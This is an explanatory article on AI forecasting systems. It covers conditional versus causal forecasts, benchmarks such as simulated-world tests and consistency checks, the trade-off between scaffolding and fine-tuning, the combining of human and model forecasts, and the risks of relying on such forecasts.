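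The forecasts differ because a decision to enter is evidence about conditions. An outsider who hears that the managers chose to enter can infer that conditions are good with 82% probability, while an order to enter regardless reveals nothing. If $S$ is success, $E$ is entry and $c$ stands for the conditions, then

$$P(S \mid E) = \sum_c P(S \mid E, c)\,P(c \mid E), \qquad P(S \mid do(E)) = \sum_c P(S \mid E, c)\,P(c)$$

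where $do(E)$ means that someone imposes entry from outside.

On policy questions, the gap between conditional probabilities and causal effects can be very large. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the probability that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage if the United States passed a pause on training frontier models by the end of 2026, and if it did not. The answers were 62% and 8%. The model gave a pause only a 1.5% chance and reasoned that Congress would pass one so quickly only after a severe shock, so the higher figure did not mean that the pause would cause the damage. A policymaker who read the two numbers as the effect of supporting a pause would be badly misled.

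A leader's state of mind can influence a forecast in the same way. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines a market on the risk of nuclear war if Donald Trump sends US forces to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The market price would reflect both the danger of the order itself and what the order would suggest about Trump's mood to take other risks.

Robin Hanson, an economist who has long advocated using such markets to make decisions, argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that the two kinds of estimate differ only when the decision depends on information the forecasters lack. In the market-entry example, a forecaster who knew that conditions were good would answer 80% to both questions. Hanson therefore recommends letting decision-makers trade in the market, or making some decisions at random. If the company decided by coin toss, 55% of its entries would succeed.

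AI forecasters allow another approach, which Alexander describes after talking to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. A model can forecast the outcome with and without the action under every combination of background factors. Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but feasible for a model. Averaging the forecasts, with each combination weighted by its probability, applies the formula for $do(E)$. This works only if the factors include whatever influences both the decision and the outcome. They must also exclude consequences of the action, such as a rival's price cut, because holding those fixed would remove part of the effect.

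FutureSearch's commercial product changes only the model's instructions, telling it to imagine advising the decision-maker and to forecast the outcome under each option, allowing for other people's reactions. FutureSearch considers the answers causal if one identifiable person is deciding, supplies the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Supplying the context partly addresses Hanson's point about missing information. However, the company's evidence that this works comes from reading the model's reasoning, not from comparing forecasts with outcomes, and the company concedes that the method doesn't fix the AI pause example.

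### Tests in simulated worlds

Nobody can fully check such forecasts in the real world, because the company either enters the market or doesn't. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by replaying computer simulations. In Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilizations, they paused eight games at turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times with different random events. The share of continuations in which an event happened gave its true probability. Twenty-four models read a report on the game, forecast an event, learned one fact about what happened after turn 60, and forecast again.

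When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often too far or not far enough. On average, the revised forecasts were no better than the original ones, and only 7 of the 24 models improved overall.

Most of the models' error came from misunderstanding the game, so these results don't show that conditions are their main problem. The average squared gap between the revised forecasts and the true probabilities was 0.119, while a forecaster who knew each event's true probability beforehand and then ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015. Simple base rates from the other games beat every model, scoring 0.064. A good scaffold might do better, because Lee and colleagues gave the models only a text report to read and ran them at low reasoning effort wherever they could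 control it.

The models did better at forecasting the effect of an action in a simulated epidemic. Some of the population received a vaccine on day 21, and the models forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 or 60. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. The result is encouraging, but the task was easier than most strategic questions because textbooks explain what vaccines do and the virus doesn't plan a response. The researchers also imposed the vaccine, so the models couldn't draw a misleading inference from someone's decision to use it.

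An earlier test by the institute was less favourable. According to Alexander, it found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there still rated AI below top superforecasters on such questions but expected gradual improvement. They were preparing a benchmark to measure the difference better.

### Misreading leaders and institutions

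Strategists also need to predict what other people will do. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) examined how well agents do this. Its 1,417 yes/no questions date from October 2025, resolved by the end of that year, and cover subjects such as regulation, court cases and diplomacy. The agents searched a frozen collection of about 15 million documents, so their searches could not return later news.

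The team, from FutureSearch, also built a stronger forecaster to compare them with. Its methods included averaging runs, supplying forecasts of related questions and recalibration. On the 1,367 questions that every system answered, the scores were:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| FutureSearch's system | 0.119 |
| Average of four agent runs | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 0.130 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro agent | 0.141 |
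| GPT-5.4 agent | 0.152 |

FutureSearch's system beat the best single agent by 0.011 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.017), and simple averaging achieved nearly half of that gain. A forecaster who was 10 percentage points away from the true probability on every question would score 0.01 worse than one who gave the true probabilities. Liptay and colleagues warn that their system may be overfitted to these questions, but FutureSearch later reported a similar lead, 0.010, over the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

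Expert forecasters then reviewed the Opus agent's work on 130 questions, chosen because its forecasts had been among the worst or had trailed FutureSearch's system by the most. They found serious errors of strategic reasoning on 24 of them. The agent mainly misjudged leaders' incentives and whether they would do what they said. It also relied too heavily on base rates after circumstances had changed. This count can't be turned into an overall error rate, because nobody reviewed the questions on which the agent had scored well, and it may have reasoned badly on some of those too.

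One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would start a new nationwide strike of at least a week by the end of 2025. They were already on a two-week warning strike, and their union's president had said that the next phase would be total. The agent gave a 72% chance. It had read the president's comment that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final analysis. FutureSearch's system gave 30%, noting that negotiators had made progress on five of seven demands and that the union usually allowed the government some weeks after a warning strike. The union suspended its strike and signed an agreement in December.

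On another question, the agent gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed recycling and waste bill. It ran 17 searches about the bill's progress but none about the UN climate summit that Brazil was due to host in November. FutureSearch's system gave 70% because the government would want something to show at the summit, and the house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. In a second run, the Opus agent found out about the summit but gave it too little weight, raising its forecast to only 35%.

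FutureSearch's system was also much more likely than the single agents to discuss how its forecast might turn out wrong. This was among the three most prominent features of 38% of its explanations, compared with 4% to 10% of theirs. But only the system's explanations followed a set structure, and FutureSearch says in *Measuring AI Self-Awareness* that it doesn't know whether discussing how a forecast might be wrong improves accuracy.

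Despite the paper's title, all these questions are short, public and answerable with yes or no. They test whether an agent understands politicians and unions, but not whether it can forecast how those groups would respond to the user's actions. Liptay and colleagues leave conditional questions to future work. An agent that understands a rival correctly might still make a bad decision, since *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models in strategic games did not reliably turn their beliefs into the best choices.

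### Five years ahead

Both human and machine forecasts get worse as the horizon grows. The models also seem to underestimate how much can change. In Freeciv, Lee and colleagues asked models for a value that the outcome should exceed only 25% of the time, but outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 56% of the time. Models made the same mistake on historical US measles data, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the corresponding value 82% of the time.

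More capable models may not fix this. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts when growth was accelerating and a sudden break was possible, as in epidemics and financial bubbles. The pattern is not general, though, because in the same team's later Freeciv test, more capable models did better on numerical questions at every horizon.

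AI progress may be an example of change that forecasters underestimate. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, which it did. One surprise is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. Some experts still doubt that forecasters have a special problem here.

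Five-year forecasts are hard to correct through training or backtesting. A question asked in late 2020 about late 2025 has a known answer, but a current model's training data covers most of the years in between. A fair test would need a model whose training data ends in 2020, and models that old are far too weak to represent today's.

### Consistency as a substitute for outcomes

Researchers can check long-range forecasts for contradictions without waiting to learn the outcomes. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. A later deadline can't make an event less likely, so if a model gives a human landing on Mars a 15% chance by 2030 and 12% by 2035, at least one forecast is wrong.

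Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten such rules. They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For a forecast $p$ of an event and $r$ of its negation, the guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-r)} + \sqrt{(1-p)r}\right)$$

The measure is zero when $p + r = 1$. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 0.010, while forecasts of 89% and 1% give 0.057. Both pairs add up to ten points more or less than 100%, but the measure gives more weight to errors near 0%, as a logarithmic score does.

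They then compared consistency with Brier scores on questions that had resolved. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate:

| Rule | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
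| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency with the rule for conditional probabilities was the best predictor of accuracy. Part of the relationship reflects general ability, since scores on a general knowledge test also correlated with accuracy (0.55 and 0.38). All the models are now outdated. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, clearly violated the negation rule on more than half of the pairs.

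A contradiction between forecasts proves that at least one is wrong, but a forecaster can avoid contradictions and still be inaccurate. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the negation rule. Forecasts of a 5% chance of war by 2028, a 10% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance of no war by 2030 are consistent, even if war is almost certain. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will eventually show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

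Arithmetic can make contradictory forecasts consistent without showing which one was wrong. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% probability and its negation 50%. The smallest adjustment that makes them consistent changes them to 60% and 40%. If 70% was right, the forecast of the event is now worse, although the pair as a whole is closer to the truth.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, therefore trained a model to look at the reasons behind each forecast. For every question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, such as the opposite event and a series of easier and harder versions. GPT-5.1 with web search forecast each question separately. A small Qwen model, fine-tuned on ForecastBench questions, then read all the forecasts and explanations together and revised them. On 1,587 later ForecastBench questions, the original forecasts scored 0.152. The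 alternatives compare as follows:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest consistent adjustment | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. Without the explanations, the fine-tuned model's improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of its gain depended on the evidence in them. The fine-tuned model beat the average of ten runs by only about 0.004 in Brier score.

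Training and scaffolding worked together here, but only on questions that resolved within months. Training doesn't always make forecasts more consistent, as OpenForecaster's mixed results showed. Over long horizons, consistency checks are most useful for finding forecasts that need more work.

### Possibilities nobody has listed

Every method discussed so far starts with a given question. A strategist's worst surprise may be an event that nobody thought to ask about, and Brier scores don't measure a model's ability to think of such events. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which human experts break a large debate, such as the one over AI risk, into forecastable questions whose answers would change their overall view. A company could likewise replace "Will our industry survive?" with questions about particular technologies, laws and competitors.

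A language model could propose thousands of such questions, but the forecasting tests described here don't show how often it would generate the important ones. Liptay and colleagues found that unlikely, disruptive events were prominent in only 3% of their best system's explanations and in less than 1% of those from the single agents. These figures measure how much attention such events received, not whether the models identified the right ones.

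### Which route is likelier to carry over?

No published experiment compares a scaffold with fine-tuning on causal, five-year or open-ended questions, so any answer is an inference. Scaffolds seem more likely than fine-tuning to carry over, at least in part. A company can give a scaffold its own documents, have it forecast each option separately and check the answers for contradictions. None of these steps requires resolved questions. The company can also switch to a better general model. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the ranking of models correlated strongly with a general index of AI capability (0.86), which suggests that switching would usually help.

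The parts of a scaffold that developers fit to past outcomes are less likely to carry over to strategic questions. Platt scaling with Alur and colleagues' value of 1.73 turns 70% into 81%. That adjustment may help a model whose forecasts about next month are too close to 50%, but it could make the same model's forecasts about 2031 badly overconfident.

All fine-tuning is limited because it depends on resolved questions. A model trained on questions that resolve within weeks may learn that things usually stay as they are, which is a worse guide to the next five years. In Igoe and colleagues' biology experiments, calibration carried over to new fields but discrimination mostly did not, and a strategist needs discrimination to choose between options. Training might still teach useful habits, such as reading evidence more carefully.

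Simulated worlds could reduce fine-tuning's disadvantage by supplying unlimited conditional and causal questions with known answers. Lee and colleagues propose training models this way, but researchers have not yet tested whether the skills would transfer to real events.

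## How should decision-makers use these forecasts?

A forecast helps a decision-maker only if a different number would have led to a different choice. Suppose a factory can spend 1 unit of money on a precaution that prevents a loss of 5. If the probability of the loss is $p$, doing nothing costs $5p$ on average, so the factory should pay whenever $p$ is above 20%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) gives the equivalent rule for investments, which is to invest when the probability of success exceeds the cost divided by the payoff.

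If the forecast is 15% and the true probability is 25%, the factory does nothing and loses 1.25 on average when it could have paid 1, so the error costs it 0.25. If the forecast is 70% and the true probability is 60%, the factory pays either way and the error costs nothing. Yet both forecasts are off by 10 percentage points, and both errors add 0.01 to the expected Brier score.

The Brier score is still relevant to decisions, because it reflects an average over all possible thresholds. Let $L$ be the loss, $c$ the cost of the precaution as a share of $L$, and $q$ the true probability. A forecast of $p$ leads to the wrong choice only if $c$ lies between $p$ and $q$, and the mistake then costs $L|q-c|$. If $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average cost of the error is

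$$L\left|\int_p^q (q-c)\,dc\right| = \frac{L(p-q)^2}{2}$$

Improving the Brier score by 0.01 is therefore worth, on average, about 0.5% of the loss at stake, or $5,000 on a decision with $1 million at risk. An organisation whose decisions all have similar thresholds could gain much more, or nothing.

The probability threshold for taking precautions against rare disasters is very low. If the loss is 100 times the cost of the precaution, the threshold is 1%. Murphy's system normally doesn't forecast below 2%, so a decision-maker relying on it would take the precaution every time. A lower limit that protects a tournament score can therefore make forecasts useless for this kind of decision.

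The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works. If the precaution only halves the probability of the loss, the factory should pay for it only when the forecast probability is above 40%. That forecast must also be for what would happen if the factory did nothing, which an ordinary conditional forecast may not provide.

Thresholds also show when to stop researching. If the threshold is 20% and several runs of a system give probabilities between 35% and 60%, further research is unlikely to change the decision. If the runs give probabilities between 12% and 30%, further research may be worthwhile.

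### Building, training or buying a forecaster

An organisation can build a scaffold around a general model, fine-tune a model, or buy forecasts. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, paid FutureSearch $8 to forecast whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Building a scaffold doesn't require a large company. According to Metaculus, seven of the ten best bot makers in its spring 2026 tournament were hobbyists.

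| | General model in a scaffold | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can build it | A programmer with access to a model and a search service | A team that can also prepare dated evidence, run training and check for leaks |
| When a better general model appears | Switch models and test again | Train and test again |
| Resolved questions needed | Enough for testing and recalibration | Hundreds or thousands for training, and others for testing |
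| Confidential documents | Go to the provider, unless the model runs on the organisation's own computers | The same, and the model may also memorize what it trains on |
| Cost per forecast | About $0.24 with Claude Opus 4.5 | About $0.011 with a small model |
| What an auditor can check | Searches, pages read, calculations and intermediate forecasts | The same, plus the training data, but not easily what the model learned from it |

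The cost figures come from Afifi and colleagues, whose agents used about 36,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 2,200 of output per question, whichever model they ran on. The difference in cost is therefore due to model size, and a small model without fine-tuning would be just as cheap, though less accurate.

The savings from cheaper forecasts may not cover the cost of training. One bot maker spent $1,670 fine-tuning o4-mini for a Metaculus tournament. At a saving of 23 cents per forecast, an organisation would need to make about 7,300 forecasts to recover that amount, not counting staff time.

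For an organisation that wants to fine-tune a model, resolved questions are harder to get than money. Afifi and colleagues trained on 2,113 of them, and a company that resolves 100 relevant questions a year would need 21 years to collect that many. The company could train on public questions instead, but in Igoe and colleagues' biology experiments, discrimination mostly didn't carry over to new fields. Most organisations should therefore start with a scaffold. Fine-tuning makes more sense for an organisation that forecasts thousands of similar events with quick outcomes, such as supply chain disruptions.

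With either scaffolding or fine-tuning, an organization can keep its documents private by running an open-weight model in-house. Its web searches can still reveal its plans to the search company, for example when it looks up a possible merger partner. Searching a stored archive avoids this, but the news will be older.

### Checking what produced the number

A written rationale is weaker evidence than a log of what the system did, because the model's probability may not depend on the reasons it gives. In Li and colleagues' experiment, models' forecasts seemed to benefit from knowledge of later events that their reasoning almost never mentioned. Sarfati and colleagues' model usually gave the same answer when it could not reason first. Harford points out that human experts are also good at giving plausible justifications for their own judgments.

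Reading an agent's logs can reveal mistakes that don't show up in its score. In June 2026, Afifi and colleagues' trained agent forecast whether Donald Trump would meet Iranian officials by the end of that month. It searched for his 2024 campaign positions and listed as an uncertainty whether he would change his approach if elected in 2024, although that election had taken place 19 months earlier. Its forecast still earned a good Brier score of 0.04.

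An auditor can test a system's explanation for a forecast by changing the evidence. If the explanation relies on one article, the auditor can remove it, run the system several more times, and compare the average forecasts with and without the article. If the average barely changes, the article probably mattered less than the explanation implied.

### Do people still improve the forecasts?

In the best-known early experiment with chatbot assistance, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024, *AI-Augmented Predictions*) asked 991 people six numerical questions, such as the closing value of a share index at the end of 2023. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 told to follow the habits of superforecasters, and another could consult a version told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group used a much weaker model that gave no forecasts.

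Both GPT-4 assistants improved accuracy, by between 24% and 28%. The deliberately bad assistant did surprisingly well largely because of one question, about computing power on the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the gains were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. The bad assistant's own forecasts were often very inaccurate. Its estimate of how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023 was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good one. People must have ignored some of its advice or got something else from the conversation.

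Less visibly, the bad assistant also made the group's median answers less accurate. An analysis in the first version of the paper left out the Bitcoin question and measured errors in standard deviations of the control group's answers. The average person with the bad assistant had a smaller error than the average person in the control group (0.44 compared with 0.61), but the group's median answers had twice the error of the control group's (0.26 compared with 0.13). Schoenegger and colleagues don't establish why, but a likely reason is that the assistant pulled people in the same direction, so their errors no longer cancelled out.

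More recent studies test whether people can improve on the model's own forecast. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had students and other adults discuss live Polymarket questions in teams of three and then forecast individually. Ming sorted those with access to a language model into three groups by how they used it.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
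|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to confirm a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Most people using AI did worse than the models alone. Those looking for confirmation would have done better by always answering 50%. The nine who did best scored higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, but this is a pilot study with very small groups. Teammates also discussed the same questions, so their results aren't independent. Ming grouped people after watching how they worked, so the study can't show that teaching someone to work like the best group would improve their forecasts.

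The results for human input were less encouraging in a live business contest, where combining human and AI judgments did not beat the best AI model. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), compared forecasts of how much money 30 technology projects would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The human forecasters were 346 managers and three investors with MBAs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of project pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human.

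Csaszar and colleagues identified the best model only after the results were in, whereas a company would have to choose one beforehand. That model's rank correlation with the actual results was 0.74, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 because there were only 30 projects. The managers and models in the study worked from the same project descriptions, but in practice a manager may know things the model doesn't.

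### How a weaker forecaster can help

A forecaster can be less accurate than an existing forecast and still improve it. Let $g$ be the existing forecast, $f$ the new one and $y$ the outcome. An organisation can move a fraction $w$ of the way from $g$ to $f$. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, show that the best weight and the resulting improvement in Brier score are

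$$w^* = -\frac{E[(f-g)(g-y)]}{E[(f-g)^2]}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{\left(E[(f-g)(g-y)]\right)^2}{E[(f-g)^2]}$$

The new forecast should get a positive weight if it tends to be lower than the existing forecast when the existing one is too high, and higher when the existing one is too low. For example, if a market puts the probability of an interest-rate cut at 70%, a model puts it at 55%, and the best weight on the model is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%.

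Tiwari and colleagues tested four open-weight models without search on 4,974 questions. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecasts', which came from markets, crowds and statistical methods. Combining the models with those forecasts still improved the score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%), or about 0.0025. The models contributed more where markets had little trading or crowds were small. Their contribution roughly halved when they were given the existing forecast first, which is a good reason to withhold it.

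Other tests give conflicting results on whether models add anything to a market price. Alur and colleagues beat the price by blending it with their system's forecasts, giving the system about a third of the weight. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the market scored 0.176, and a blend with 20% of the weight on four models scored slightly worse, at 0.179. Applying the formula to the published scores suggests that giving the models any positive weight would not have helped.

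An organisation therefore needs its own records to choose the weight. Byun and Wilder prove that someone who knows how the human's and the AI's errors are related can benefit from almost any new information in the AI's forecast. Without that knowledge, improvement is much harder to guarantee, especially if both tend to make the same mistakes. On forecasts of 43 social science experiments, human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.22. Asking the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered this to −0.34, but none of the other prompts tested made it negative.

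### A documented use: threats to American democracy

Bright Line Watch is a research group that monitors democracy in the United States. Its report *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares forecasts from political scientists, the Metaculus community and three commercial AI systems (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch). The questions are about possible threats to democracy, such as a president suspending the right to challenge detention in court.

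The AI systems were useful partly because they noticed things that had already happened. One question was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. The Metaculus community put the probability at 7%, while Preseen and FutureSearch put it at 100% and 99% because a recently retired vice admiral was already running for Congress. Metaculus then resolved the question as Yes. FutureSearch also found a government contract that settled another question.

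The same tendency produced errors. Preseen gave a 98% chance that some state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the Metaculus community gave 3%. Bright Line Watch found the evidence insufficient to resolve that question. Such disputes help explain why the community's forecasts and the median AI forecasts correlated at only 0.30 for 2025–2026 but at 0.88 for 2027–2028, which had not yet begun.

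Despite agreement on average, the AI systems' forecasts sometimes differed greatly. For 2027–2028, Preseen gave a 27% chance that at least two judges or legislators would be victims of murder or attempted murder, while FutureSearch gave 87%. A government that bought only one of these forecasts would not have known how much the probability depended on the supplier.

Published explanations made the forecasts easier to check. Bright Line Watch also asked the experts and two of the AI systems to assume that an event had occurred and forecast what would follow, and one of FutureSearch's rationales showed that it had not made the assumption. Such conditional forecasts are still useful because the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds may call for different responses. For example, if the Justice Department announces a case against a leading opposition figure, experts see a 79% chance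 of charges but only a 7% chance of a conviction by 2030.

This use is documented in research, but it doesn't show that the forecasts improved anyone's decisions. Companies' claims of trading profits, such as FutureSearch's report of beating the stock market by 25%, are even weaker evidence. Even if the profits are real, the success may not carry over to other work, because a trader can choose to bet only when a price looks wrong, while a minister or manager has to answer the question at hand.

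### The risks of relying on them

If many institutions use the same few models, they may all make the same mistake at once. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd. It also looks for signs that the models' biases spread to human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. After allowing for movement towards the truth, it finds no significant shift in human forecasts towards the models' forecasts (p = 0.36).

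That result is only slightly reassuring. The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it measured the new forecasts from February 2023, when few people could have been relying on ChatGPT. An organisation can reduce the risk by combining models that make different mistakes, as Aitchison and colleagues recommend, and by keeping some human forecasts independent.

Someone could also plant evidence to influence a forecast, since a single fake article can reverse one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* argues that prediction markets resist manipulation better than platforms like Metaculus, because other traders can profit by betting against the attacker. That protection weakens if most traders use AI systems that read the same fake article. For important decisions, staff should trace each decisive claim to its original source, since ten articles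 may all repeat one false report.

Forecasts can also change the events they describe. A published warning that a bank may fail can start a run on it, while a warning of famine can bring aid that prevents it. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz's remark that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there, and says that powerful companies will control many machine forecasting systems.

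This effect also makes forecasts harder to score. If the factory takes a fully effective precaution whenever the forecast probability of a loss is above 20%, none of those losses will occur, and a good forecaster will look far too pessimistic. The factory should record which precautions it took and score those cases separately. It can also test the forecaster on events it can't influence, such as a supplier's strike.

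People may give an AI forecast too much weight simply because it is a precise number from a machine. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people forecast outcomes for an imaginary city and then see advice. When people received two AI recommendations, they gave their own first estimate only about a third of the weight. That could be sensible if the advice is good, but the experimenters had chosen the recommended numbers, so the result shows how much the advice influenced people, not whether they were right to trust it.

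The opposite mistake is to accept only welcome forecasts. Alexander, whose allies are working towards a US–China treaty to slow down AI, asked two systems how likely one was and got answers of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided that the systems probably don't answer this question well, but admitted that this looked bad. The objection is reasonable for such an unusual question, but it would be more convincing if Alexander had raised it before seeing the answers.

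### A workable routine

Before asking an AI system for a forecast, decision-makers should write down the question, the deadline, the rule for deciding the outcome and the probability at which they would act. This makes it harder to adjust the threshold to fit the answer. They should also record their own forecast beforehand and not show it to the system, so that the two forecasts stay independent. They can then combine the two with a fixed formula. In Ming's pilot, the people who used AI to check a prior guess did worst, so comparing the forecasts informally may be worse than using a formula.

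The record should include the date, the model version, the evidence, each forecast and the decision. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), for example, gives the dates of its forecasts, which range from June to August, and keeps resolved and cancelled questions visible. Without those dates, a later forecast could look more skilful just because it was based on newer information.

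The organisation should then score the system on its own questions against a simple baseline, such as the base rate, a market price or a single answer from a current general model. If the expensive system can't beat the baseline, the organisation should use the baseline instead. Detecting a gap of 0.01 in Brier score can take 200 questions even when two systems mostly agree, so it helps to include many small questions from the same field, such as whether a shipment will arrive on time.

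Until enough questions have resolved, the weights should stay close to a sensible default. Tiwari and colleagues' method keeps the existing forecast until 150 questions have resolved. After that, it calculates general weights from all the questions and separate weights for each source of forecasts. If a source has $n$ resolved questions, its own weights get a share of $n/(n+50)$ and the general weights get the rest. For a source with 25 resolved questions, its own weights count for a third.

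Staff should still do some forecasting themselves. Harford argues that planning for possible futures is valuable partly because it brings experts and decision-makers together to think, and that benefit is lost if they only read the system's forecast. Staff may also know things that the system can't find, such as a customer's private complaint.

Finally, people have to decide what the outcomes are worth. In the factory example, the loss of 5 might cover only the owner's property. If an accident would also do 5 units of damage to the neighbours' homes, counting that damage lowers the threshold from 20% to 10%. A forecast of 15%, which was too low to justify the precaution before, would then justify it.
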